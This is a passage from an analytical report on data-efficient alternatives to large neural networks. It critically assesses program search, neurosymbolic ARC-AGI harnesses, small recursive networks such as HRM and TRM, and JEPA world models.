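By early December 2026, Ndea had published no benchmark scores or other results, and no paper or other account of how symbolic descent works. Its company profile, Y Combinator's *Ndea*, lists a team of 15 and an ambition to speed up science. Ndea's promise of extreme data efficiency therefore rests on the general argument for short programs and on earlier systems such as DreamCoder. Chollet has also speculated that human-level AI might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code working with a large knowledge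 base, but someone or something would still have to produce that knowledge base.

### AlexNot's claimed 5,000-fold saving

The most striking measured claim for program search concerns AlexNot, a solver for ARC-AGI puzzles that uses no neural network. Case and Danger built it outside the large laboratories and describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). AlexNot looks for the programs that best compress a puzzle, scoring each on its errors and complexity. An evolutionary search varies and selects the candidates. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search using what psychologists call core knowledge, which consists of near-universal human concepts such as movement, counting, and same versus different. AlexNot returns a weighted set of possible answers, and people can read all of its reasoning as code.

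AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. It used 30 CPU-seconds per task, which Case and Danger price at $0.000035. They describe the score as on par with the top three entries of 2025, at less than a 5,000th of the cost. The contest report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), lists the winning entry, NVARC, at $0.20 per task, which is about 5,700 times AlexNot's price.

That ratio compares systems with unequal scores. The top three entries scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. AlexNot is level with the third, but the calculation uses the price of the winner, which scored almost twice as high. An efficiency multiplier requires equal performance, and nobody has shown what AlexNot would cost at 24%. It could cost a lot, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 30 primitives and no guide, multiplying the budget by 5,700 lets the search reach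 programs only about two and a half steps longer. With a guide that gives each correct step a probability of 1/3, the gain is about eight steps.

The entries also faced different tasks. The 2025 scores come from private tasks, while AlexNot's comes from public ones, which developers can study as they choose their primitives. The public set has 120 tasks, so AlexNot's 13.33% means it solved 16. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that score is roughly 8% to 21%.

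The best evidence that AlexNot works on unseen puzzles is its combination with NVARC, which scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, 7.5 points above NVARC's private score. The two scores may refer to different hidden tasks, which could account for part of the gain. AlexNot ran on all 240 hidden tasks in less than five minutes, so even a few extra solutions would justify the compute.

The prices leave out costs on both sides. NVARC's developers did much of their work before the contest. As NVIDIA explains, they moved the complex reasoning offline, using larger models to generate synthetic puzzles and then training smaller models on the results. Counting that work would increase AlexNot's advantage. But AlexNot's price also omits the work of its designers, who wrote knowledge into the system with help from Anthropic's Claude models on code and research. That price works out to about 0.4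 cents per CPU core-hour. At 4 cents, a more typical rental price, the ratio would be about 600.

A small network without pretraining is a closer baseline. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, without synthetic puzzles. It scored 44% on the original benchmark and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. If the ARC-AGI-2 run also cost 67 cents, it cost about 0.56 cents for each of 120 tasks, or 160 times AlexNot's price for about half its score. AlexNot's advantage is still large, but it is far smaller than 5,000-fold, and some of it comes from the hand-written concepts that Vakde deliberately did without.

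The 2025 entries are also an old baseline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that by December 2026 a system of language-model agents had reached 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard under the contest's hardware limits. AlexNot is much cheaper per attempt, but it can't do most of what that system can.

Case and Danger call AlexNot a proof of concept and don't propose going back to purely symbolic AI. Its score of 13.33% without a neural network shows that search with good primitives can solve some puzzles designed to be hard for search. A second version, AlexNot-ODE, recovers known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements.

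### New domains need new primitives

The main objection to program synthesis as a general replacement for deep learning is that each new domain needs new primitives. AlexNot's pattern-matchers for grids, for example, would not help translate French or diagnose an engine fault. If people have to write the primitives, the reduction in data and compute depends on human work that grows with the number of domains. A language model, by contrast, learns its general knowledge from text, without engineers listing the concepts.

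Library learning is the usual reply, since DreamCoder developed vector operations and inverse-square laws that nobody had given it. But a library is built from solved tasks, so some tasks must be solvable in the starting language, though in text editing only 3.7% of the test problems were. Ellis and colleagues also supplied knowledge less obviously, by giving the system the position of every block in a tower and by using networks designed for images when the tasks were pictures. DreamCoder learned a separate library for each domain, and Ellis and colleagues leave open whether one system could learn many domains together.

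DreamCoder can start with less built-in knowledge, but learning then takes a lot of computation. In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave it little more than a few operations from the 1959 version of Lisp and 20 introductory programming exercises. It solved all 20 and reinvented much of the standard toolkit of functional programming, but needed about five days on 64 CPUs, or nearly a year of CPU time. They concluded that learning everything from scratch was unlikely to be the best route and suggested giving future systems richer resources, such as the standard libraries of modern programming languages.

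Those libraries contain thousands of functions. With 1,000 primitives instead of 30, there are 10^30 ten-step programs. A guide that still gave each correct step a probability of 1/3 would need at most the same 59,000 tries, but it would have to choose each step from 1,000 options, in any domain. That requires broad knowledge of how people use code. So far, the systems with that knowledge are large language models, which acquired it through large-scale pretraining.

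## Neural networks that write symbolic models

Neurosymbolic systems use large language models for the broad knowledge of code that a program search needs, and code for the exactness that networks often lack. They differ mainly in which jobs they give to the network and which to the symbolic part, and that division determines what a system can save.

### Ways to divide the work

In the simplest design, a network proposes answers and an exact checker rejects the bad ones. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle. His entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* scored 43.0% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark and cost $40,000 to run.

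Checking programs against the examples makes even an unreliable network useful. If 1% of programs are correct, 300 independent tries have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct program. However, a program can fit the examples by luck and still fail on the test grid. If another 1% of programs do this, half of the programs that pass the check are wrong.

In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, write a Python program after each answer, then ran the program on the puzzle's examples as a check. Programs that passed gave a second answer that was usually right. The model's ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, but Nguyen and Trinh also retrained the model and changed how it divided its time between puzzles, so the check accounts for only part of the gain.

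Robots often use another design, in which a network handles perception and movement while a symbolic planner chooses the order of the steps. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025) applies it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The symbolic rule for a move has preconditions (nothing lies on the disk or on its destination, and the destination is larger) and effects (the disk is now on its destination, and whatever was under it is free). The robot learns separate skills for reaching, picking up and dropping.

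The planner needs almost no computation to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Three disks have only 27 possible arrangements, and the shortest solution takes seven moves. Four disks have 81 arrangements and need 15 moves under the same rule. A network that had to learn the whole sequence from demonstrations could need much more data and energy. But the saving depends on the puzzle having few objects, exact rules and a clear goal. Folding laundry has no short list of possible arrangements, and in larger problems planning can become the slowest step. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, warns that slow symbolic search can delay a robot's actions.

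*NS-VLA* (2026) tests a lighter mix of neural and symbolic methods on less rigid tasks. It adds a symbolic layer to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The layer breaks the instruction into steps and moves to the next step only when that step's preconditions hold. On a real robot arm, the system succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts at picking, moving and placing objects, compared with 40 of 100 for an ordinary vision-language-action model. The trial did not measure energy use, and the large network still runs throughout. If each attempt used the same energy, the higher success rate would cut the energy per success by a third, far less than a planner could save on the Towers of Hanoi.

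Both robot systems rely on symbols that suit the task. A language model can instead write the symbolic model as a program and revise it as observations come in. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions, became the main test of this approach in 2026.

### How Schema learns a game

The leading models of early 2026 did very badly at these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't build a theory of the game from it. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found by its sixth move that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container before dipping it to copy the target picture. In another game, it completed the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking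 did, kept that theory and got stuck on the second level.

Schema, a harness from the company Impossible Research and its academic partners, makes the model write its theory down as code. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, divide the task into state grounding, which turns the raw grid into objects and variables, and mechanism discovery, which finds how actions change them. An invented game with a block and a "right" button shows the cycle:

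1. **Describe the state.** The grid has 4,096 cells. The model reduces them to a block at column 10 and a grey line at column 14.
2. **Write the mechanism.** After one press moves the block to column 11, the model writes a program in which "right" adds one to the block's column.
3. **Test it against the record.** Three more presses take the block to columns 12, 13 and 13. The program predicted 14 for the last one, so it is wrong.
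4. **Revise it.** Two new programs fit the whole record. In one, the grey line is a wall. In the other, the block can make only three moves. Pressing "left" separates them, because a block that had used up its moves would stay still.
5. **Plan inside the program.** With four possible actions there are about a million ten-move plans. The program can simulate them all without making a move in the game.
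6. **Act and compare.** If the game departs from the prediction, the model goes back to the description or the mechanism.

This is program synthesis guided by a language model, in a system that can also choose its next example. That choice matters because one well-chosen action, as in the fourth step, can rule out a theory that many repetitions of "right" would not. The fifth step replaces actions with computation, which suits a benchmark that counts only actions.

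Schema scored 98.98% on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In ARC Prize's standard setup, Sol had scored 13.33% on the same games. The Schema scores are somewhat inflated, because any game with a score below 80% got a second run with a stronger model or more reasoning, and the better result counted. The harness's designers could also study the games, since they are public.

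Similar designs reached similar scores. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a Python model of the game, checks it against past observations and rewrites it to make it simpler, a practical stand-in for minimum description length. A version of this agent scored 99.0% on the public games for $400. In a follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models* (2026), Rodionov acknowledged that the original agent combined these ideas, so it was unclear which one mattered.

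An elaborate harness may not be necessary. PRO-LONG, a simpler one, keeps the full history of a game in a log that the model can search with code. It scored about as well as Schema and a similar harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens, according to *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by Strands Agents, whose toolkit builds on PRO-LONG. The agent in that toolkit still wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. Programs seem to help, but a strong model with a good memory may write them without a harness that prescribes each stage.

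### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

On the hidden games, where ARC Prize runs the tests itself, the best frontier model scored 0.51% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.78% in July. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features.

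OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why memory matters so much. The standard setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

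The standard setup tests every company's model through the same minimal interface, while the setup with memory tests a model in conditions close to its normal use. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings create "a potential parity issue" but are acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. The setup with memory seems the fairer comparison with people, because they remember their own reasoning from one move to the next.

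ARC Prize also found that Astra had invented an unusually compact shorthand for its notes on objects, coordinates and plans. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize considers this a compact symbolic model of the game, though not a full programming language, and no interpreter ran it. In a separate test with PRO-LONG, Astra could run code in a sandbox. In a maze game in that test, it wrote a program for navigation, added others for combat and for moving guards, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

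### Astra against people on actions, money and energy

With memory features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the median person who finished the level. The same setting scored 98.6% on the hidden games and cost $17,332 for 55 of them. Other measures of efficiency favour people:

| Resource | GPT-6 Astra | People | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per level | 51.7% below the human baseline | Median of those who finished | Astra, about 2 times |
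| Money per game | About $315 | About $13 per attempt | People, about 25 times |
| Energy per game | About 16 kWh, if electricity is 1% of the price | 0.0033 kWh for the brain | People, about 4,700 times |

The cost comparison needs a correction because people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games. At that rate, and with ARC Prize's $5 bonus for each completed game, it costs about $35 for a person to finish a game. People are still about nine times cheaper, although their success rate may be lower on the hidden games, which are harder. If costs keep falling seven- to tenfold a year, as Roodman and Bye measured for game-based puzzles, even a 25-fold gap would disappear in about a year and a half.

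The energy figures are much rougher. ARC Prize assumes that a brain uses 20 watts, or 0.03 kWh over a 90-minute session of about nine games. At $0.20 per kWh, that is less than a tenth of a cent per game. Dividing Astra's $315 by that amount gives a ratio of about 470,000, but Astra's price also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit. The table therefore assumes that only 1% of the price pays for electricity. Even with that generous assumption, Astra uses thousands of times as much energy as a brain. None of these figures include Astra's pretraining or the human players' childhoods.

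Within the standard setup, Astra cost less to run with more reasoning. The maximum-effort run cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%, while the low-effort run cost $38,166 and scored 17.5%. With more reasoning, the model presumably wastes fewer moves before it works out a game, and each move costs money.

### ARC Prize 2026 and its hardware limits

The annual ARC Prize contest limits computation much more tightly. For ARC-AGI-2, an entry gets four NVIDIA L4 graphics cards for at most twelve hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles, or about 12 minutes on one card per puzzle. Entries have no internet access, so they cannot call a model such as Astra.

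Yi-Chia Chen won that track with 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results of December 4. Four teams passed 85%. The best score in 2025 under the same hardware limits was 24.03%, so better models and software nearly quadrupled the top score in a year without more computation at test time. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and that track's $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

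Tufa Labs had also won a prize midway through the contest with a system called The Duck. It used Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model by current standards, to write and run Python code, and dropped its oldest messages to save memory. ARC Prize noted that the other two winners at that stage simply had a model pick each action. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt The Duck's performance, and credited the system's gains to better base models and the ability to process images. ARC Prize describes The Duck as a successor to the small network that won the 2025 preview.

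Frieder's *No Silver Bullets* describes a top-ranked system in more detail. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that has 176 billion weights according to Frieder but 125 billion according to Nguyen and Trinh. To solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several agents separately write and test transformation programs. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

On ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests its ideas about a game's rules with short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when its working memory fills up. Its weights don't change during a game, so whatever it learns about that game is in its files and the text it can still see.

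The model had to be compressed to fit on the contest's computers. At the usual 16 bits per weight, its 176 billion weights would need 352 gigabytes of memory, and the four L4 cards have 96 in total. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Frieder removed some of the experts and stored the rest at three bits per weight. At that precision, even the full set of weights would need only 66 gigabytes. Further training to match the original model's outputs helped the compressed model recover lost performance. A small helper network predicted upcoming tokens to speed up text generation.

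The system's best leaderboard scores were 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and, with a single larger card and nine hours, 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the results. Nguyen and Trinh's result supports this. They ran the same model on the same four cards, also removed experts and gave the model a tool for checking programs, but reached only 56.67%. Checking programs therefore helped much less without good engineering and training around it.

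### Replacement or absorption

These results can be read as support for the symbolic camp's view of programs. Networks failed at ARC-AGI-3 when they reacted to observations without forming a theory, and many of the successful systems wrote explicit rules, tested them and planned with them. Two of the ARC-AGI-2 entries that ARC Prize verified in September 2025 also suggest that exact execution can save money. Eric Pang's system built up a library of Python programs, much as DreamCoder did, and scored 26.0% for $476, while Jeremy Berman's wrote its solutions as instructions in English and scored 29.4% for $3,648. Because the scores differ, the nearly eightfold difference in cost isn't a clean measure of efficiency.

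The evidence is stronger for the other reading, that deep learning absorbed the idea without being replaced. Astra reached 99.9% without an interpreter, which means a network can form and use symbolic models in its own reasoning. Explicit programs also did not guarantee success. On the public games, systems that built executable models scored from 19.8% to 100%, and a system with memory and tools for running code scored 5.2%. Adding more hand-designed symbolic knowledge did not reliably help either. Nguyen and Trinh built 12,000 exact rules, used them to generate 95,993 puzzles, and trained a small grid-solving network on those puzzles. None of the versions trained on synthetic puzzles beat the one trained on 1,920 real puzzles.

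Frieder's system records everything its agents write, along with the probability the model gave to each token. Reinforcement learning can then train the model on these records, building skill at writing and testing programs into the weights, so the next agent starts with that skill.

Schema and Frieder's agents are hybrids as defined earlier, so the compute used to pretrain their models still counts toward their total. They need less experience in a new game, where Astra takes about half as many actions as a person, but this doesn't reduce training compute.

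A symbolic approach could save training compute if good programs allowed the network to be much smaller. Case and Danger provide some evidence for this, since their hand-built program search improved the score of a network with at most 4 billion weights. But in Nguyen and Trinh's tests, a larger model beat a 27-billion-weight model by more than 12 points, even though both could check programs, and frontier models achieved the strongest results on ARC-AGI-3.

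## Small networks that reason by repeated updates

The systems that did best on ARC-AGI-3 reason by writing code or notes. A small recursive network instead runs the same few layers many times on its internal state, a block of numbers, and only then turns that state into an answer. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

Applying a rule repeatedly can extend its reach without making the rule larger. In a maze, a rule that marks every open cell next to a marked one reaches only the cells one step from the start when applied once, but reaches cells 110 steps away after 110 applications. An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before producing an answer. A language model gets more steps by writing out its reasoning, because every new token takes another pass through the network. A recursive network uses the extra passes to update its internal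 state, which reduces the number of weights needed but not the amount of computation.

The Universal Transformer repeated a single layer in this way in 2019. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) also covers later designs that loop several layers together or run two loops at different speeds.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The best-known two-speed design came from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a network, HRM for short, with 27 million weights in two modules. The fast module updates a state z_L at every step. The slow module updates a second state, z_H, once every few steps:

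z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x is the puzzle, and the answer comes from z_H. Ordinary loops tend to settle quickly, and further steps then barely change them. In HRM, each slow update gives the fast module a new starting point, so its state keeps changing. Each round has two cycles, each with two fast steps and one slow step, and the model can take up to 16 rounds. Each module has four layers, so *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) counts the equivalent of up to 384 layers.

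After each round of training, the network produces a complete answer. The training procedure compares it with the correct one and adjusts the weights. The next round then starts from the state the network has just reached. Within a round, backpropagation covers only the last step of each module, which saves memory. The network also has an extra output that learns to signal when to stop.

HRM had no pretraining and was trained on only about 1,000 examples per benchmark, although Wang and colleagues also added up to 1,000 altered copies of each ARC puzzle by rotating grids and swapping colours. It solved 55% of very hard Sudokus and 74.5% of large mazes, while the language models it was compared with solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. On the public ARC-AGI puzzles, it scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.0% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 34.5% and 3.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. *100x faster AI reasoning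 with fewer parameters* (Bordoloi, 2025) is an example of the enthusiastic press coverage.

Wang and colleagues say the two speeds were inspired by the brain, where higher regions of the cortex work more slowly than lower ones. As evidence of the similarity, they measured how many independent directions each module's activity varies in. After training, the slow module had about 90 and the fast one about 30, a ratio of 3. The same ratio between high and low areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. An untrained HRM showed no such gap. Wang and colleagues call this evidence correlational, and it can't show that the two speeds cause the high scores, which would require testing the model without them.

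### Taking the model apart

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported tests of HRM in August 2025. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time and measured its score on the public puzzles again.

HRM's two speeds contributed little to its score. Replacing both modules with a plain transformer of the same size, without tuning the transformer, lowered the score by only about 5 points, and part of that gap may be due to HRM using more computation.

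The rounds of refinement mattered far more. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with 16 rounds but answering after one still beat a model trained with one round by more than 15 points.

This helps explain why HRM looked so strong in the original paper. Wang and colleagues compared it with a transformer that scored 21%, and credited HRM's design for doubling that score. ARC Prize's transformer kept the refinement rounds and scored nearly as high as HRM.

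HRM trains on the solved examples from the same puzzles it is later tested on. This is legitimate because the test answers stay hidden. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the ability came from the test puzzles' own examples. In effect, gradient descent encodes a small program for each puzzle in the model's weights.

To answer a puzzle, HRM receives the test grid and a label for the puzzle, but not the puzzle's examples. It must have learned during training what the label means, so a new puzzle requires more training. ARC Prize paid $1.48 per puzzle because every run includes that training.

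### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, had other doubts about HRM. Backpropagating through only the last steps is mathematically justified if the states have stopped changing, but HRM's own plots show that they haven't. The biological arguments also made it hard to tell which parts of the design were useful.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network with about 7 million weights. It keeps a current answer y and a scratchpad z. The network updates z six times using the puzzle, y and z, then updates y once using y and z. It repeats this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and a version without attention solved 87.4% of the Sudokus. The TRM paper won the $50,000 first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

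The largest single improvement came from backpropagating through a whole cycle, as in ordinary deep learning. With HRM's shortcut instead, TRM's Sudoku score drops from 87.4% to 56.5%. Using four layers with fewer repetitions also lowered the score, to 79.5%, probably because a bigger network memorizes a thousand Sudokus too easily. Small networks could lose that advantage where data is plentiful.

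Repeated updates at answer time help more on some puzzles than on others. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public copy of TRM and found that it reached 94% of its final accuracy after the first recursion step. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle added 10.75 points, much more than the later steps. The model scored zero when given the wrong puzzle label.

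Repeated updates help more on Sudoku. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), recurrent models kept correcting cells over 16 steps, while a plain transformer still had more than 30 wrong cells. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) raised a similar network's Sudoku score from 91.2% to 96.7% just by allowing 64 rounds instead of 16.

Glass and colleagues also replaced TRM's two states with a single one in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly. Without that averaging, the Sudoku score fell to 55%, so some separation of speeds seems useful there, though it doesn't require two modules or a theory of the cortex. Their network scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 score is half a point above TRM's, a difference of less than one puzzle out of 120. A larger looped transformer, the Universal Reasoning Model, reached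 53.8% and 16.0% with twice as many training passes. The winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, with a very different amount of pretraining.

### A plain transformer for 67 cents

ARC Prize's test left open how well an ordinary network could do if someone tuned it for the task. Vakde's small transformer, compared earlier with AlexNot, is such a network, with eight standard layers and no recursion. Training took 1.5 hours on one graphics card, and the total cost of training the network and generating its answers was 67 cents. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, nearly the same as TRM.

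TRM's ARC experiments took about three days on four H100s, or 288 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour that is about $580, more than 800 times what Vakde spent. Here the scores are close enough to compare efficiency directly, and the plain transformer is more efficient. Much of the cost gap must come from engineering, since Vakde used a faster optimizer, better attention code and fewer altered copies, all of which might speed up TRM too. The result shows that a small network can get this score without recursion, though not that recursion is wasteful.

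Like HRM and TRM, Vakde's system also trains on the test puzzles' examples and gives each puzzle a learned label. Removing the labels cut the score to 24%, as did replacing a position code suited to stacked grids with a simpler one. Training on each puzzle separately cut it to 20%. These choices are unrelated to recursion, but each can change the score by 20 points.

A second ordinary design supports this. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) treats each puzzle as an image and trains a standard vision transformer from scratch. *Solving ARC with a Vision Transformer* (2025) gives that transformer's score as 60.4% with 18 million weights, though this may be the combined score of several models.

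Vakde also objects to calling TRM a 7-million-weight model, because that figure leaves out the puzzle labels. TRM learns a label of 512 numbers for each altered copy of each puzzle. With 960 puzzles and up to 1,000 copies of each, the labels could contain 490 million more weights, about 70 times the size of the network. They add little computation, but they store much of the model's information about each puzzle.

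### Pathway and the "11 times" claim

Pathway, a company that describes its models as "post-transformer", says one of them costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* (August 2026). Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience".

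The paper behind the claim is by Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*. Their model has 150 million weights. It reads a puzzle's examples one at a time and updates a memory S after each, then refines a workspace H repeatedly before it answers:

S_t = U(S_{t−1}, example t)

H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S)

BDH-CQ's weights stay fixed throughout, so it can attempt a new puzzle without the retraining that HRM and TRM need. This is an advance on those two models, although language models have learned from examples in their input since GPT-3.

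BDH-CQ solved 29.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at $0.0007 each. The baseline, GPT-5.6 Luna at its lowest reasoning effort, scored 34.2% at $0.040 each, 57 times as much per puzzle. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, which reduced the ratio to 11.

The elevenfold figure overstates BDH-CQ's advantage, because Luna scored higher and its price has to cover more than rented hardware, the only expense counted for BDH-CQ. Engdahl and colleagues also report another run with the same score that cost $0.00265 per puzzle, which reduces the advantage to about threefold. Neither BDH-CQ figure includes the cost of training, which used several large collections of ARC-style puzzles, some of them private. The comparison also leaves out Luna's ability to do other work, such as writing software and answering questions about law.

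A small transformer would have been a closer baseline, but the paper doesn't include one. Vakde's small transformer scored 44% and cost about $0.0017 per puzzle, including training. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* describes an earlier version that scored 28% with 28 million weights. These transformers need training on each new set of puzzles, so they aren't an exact match for Pathway's model. A fair test would train an ordinary transformer on Pathway's data and let it read the examples in the same way. Outsiders would struggle to run that test because Pathway keeps the model's dimensions, update rules and training recipe secret. Two co-authors from outside the company reproduced the score, but they didn't have access to the weights.

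Engdahl and colleagues tested the model's limits with puzzles they designed. After seeing examples with two to four bars, the model could sort five bars by height almost perfectly, but it sorted eight correctly in only 1 of 24 cases.

All of these results concern coloured grids. Pathway says early experiments with 1 billion to 600 billion weights follow "Transformer-like scaling laws", but the paper gives no figures for them. If the slope of the scaling curve is like a transformer's, any saving would be the same factor at every scale.

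### From puzzles to language

Sapient has also tested its approach on language, not just puzzles. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a two-speed language model with 1 billion weights for about $1,500. It scored 60.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They describe it as competitive with open models of 2 to 7 billion weights that used 96 to 432 times as much training compute.

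The architecture accounts for only part of this. HRM-Text trains on questions and answers instead of general text, learns to predict only the answers, and can read each question in both directions. Wang and colleagues added these changes one at a time, with training compute held equal:

| Model with 1 billion weights | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts questions and answers | 40.6% | 48.4% |
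| Transformer that predicts only answers | 47.7% | 69.8% |
| The same, reading questions in both directions | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| HRM with both changes | 60.7% | 84.5% |

Most of HRM-Text's claimed saving in compute is available without recursion. Changes that any transformer could adopt account for 12.6 of the 20 points gained on MMLU and 26.7 of the 36 gained on GSM8K. An ordinary transformer with 3 billion weights scored even higher on MMLU, at 56.7%, with about the same compute as HRM-Text. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scored 58.0% with about 150 times as much compute.

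The training data explains some of the rest. It consists of exercises in much the same form as the tests and includes synthetic text whose production cost isn't counted in the $1,500. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that broad factual knowledge still depends more on model size and the range of the data.

The remaining gain of 4 points on MMLU and about 9 on GSM8K over the larger transformer is the best evidence that this kind of recursion helps outside puzzles. Updating at two speeds may also matter more for language than for ARC. HRM-Text beat a single-speed loop with the same compute, and *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) found a much larger gap between the two designs at about 1.2 billion weights. However, the two-speed model in that study narrowly beat ordinary stacked layers in one comparison and lost to them in another.

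HRM-Text also needs about four times the computation per token of a transformer with the same number of weights, so it can use more computation to generate answers even though it used less in training. Its matched comparison with transformers covers only one compute budget, about a hundredth of what the open models used, so the rate at which it improves with more compute is unknown.

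## World models that predict in an abstract space

HRM-Text gained several points from having less to predict, since it learned to produce only answers, not questions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, applies a similar idea to video and other sensory input. He argues that much of what a camera records is detail that no model could predict, so a network that tries to predict every pixel wastes capacity.

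Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree. The ball's motion accounts for 10 bits of each new frame, and a good model could predict all of them. The leaves flutter almost at random and account for another 990 bits. Predicting the ball perfectly would lower a network's loss by 10 bits per frame, but learning just enough about the leaves to save 2% of their bits would lower it by about 20, so training favours learning about the leaves.

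Language has the same kind of detail. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting what will happen when someone flips a light switch down. "The lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark" are both right but share no words, so a model that predicts words has to learn each wording separately, while a model that predicts meaning can treat them as almost the same answer.

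In 2022, LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as an alternative. Its main use is as a world model, which LeCun defined in a podcast interview as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). The programs that Schema wrote for ARC-AGI-3 were also world models, but a JEPA is a neural network that learns from raw images.

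Which details a model can safely ignore depends on its purpose. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) point out in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that a model can ignore the camera's viewpoint when matching a photograph to a caption, but a robot that uses a camera to guide its actions must track it.

### How a JEPA learns

A JEPA learns from pairs of inputs, such as the visible and hidden parts of an image, or one video frame and the next:

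1. **Encode the context.** A network called the encoder turns the visible part, x, into a list of numbers, its representation. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA for control tasks, uses 192 numbers per frame.
2. **Encode the target.** The same encoder, or a similar one, turns the hidden part, y, into a representation of the same kind.
3. **Predict.** A second network, the predictor, estimates the target's representation from the context's. In a world model it also receives the action a that the agent took between the two frames.
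4. **Compare.** The loss is the distance between the two representations:

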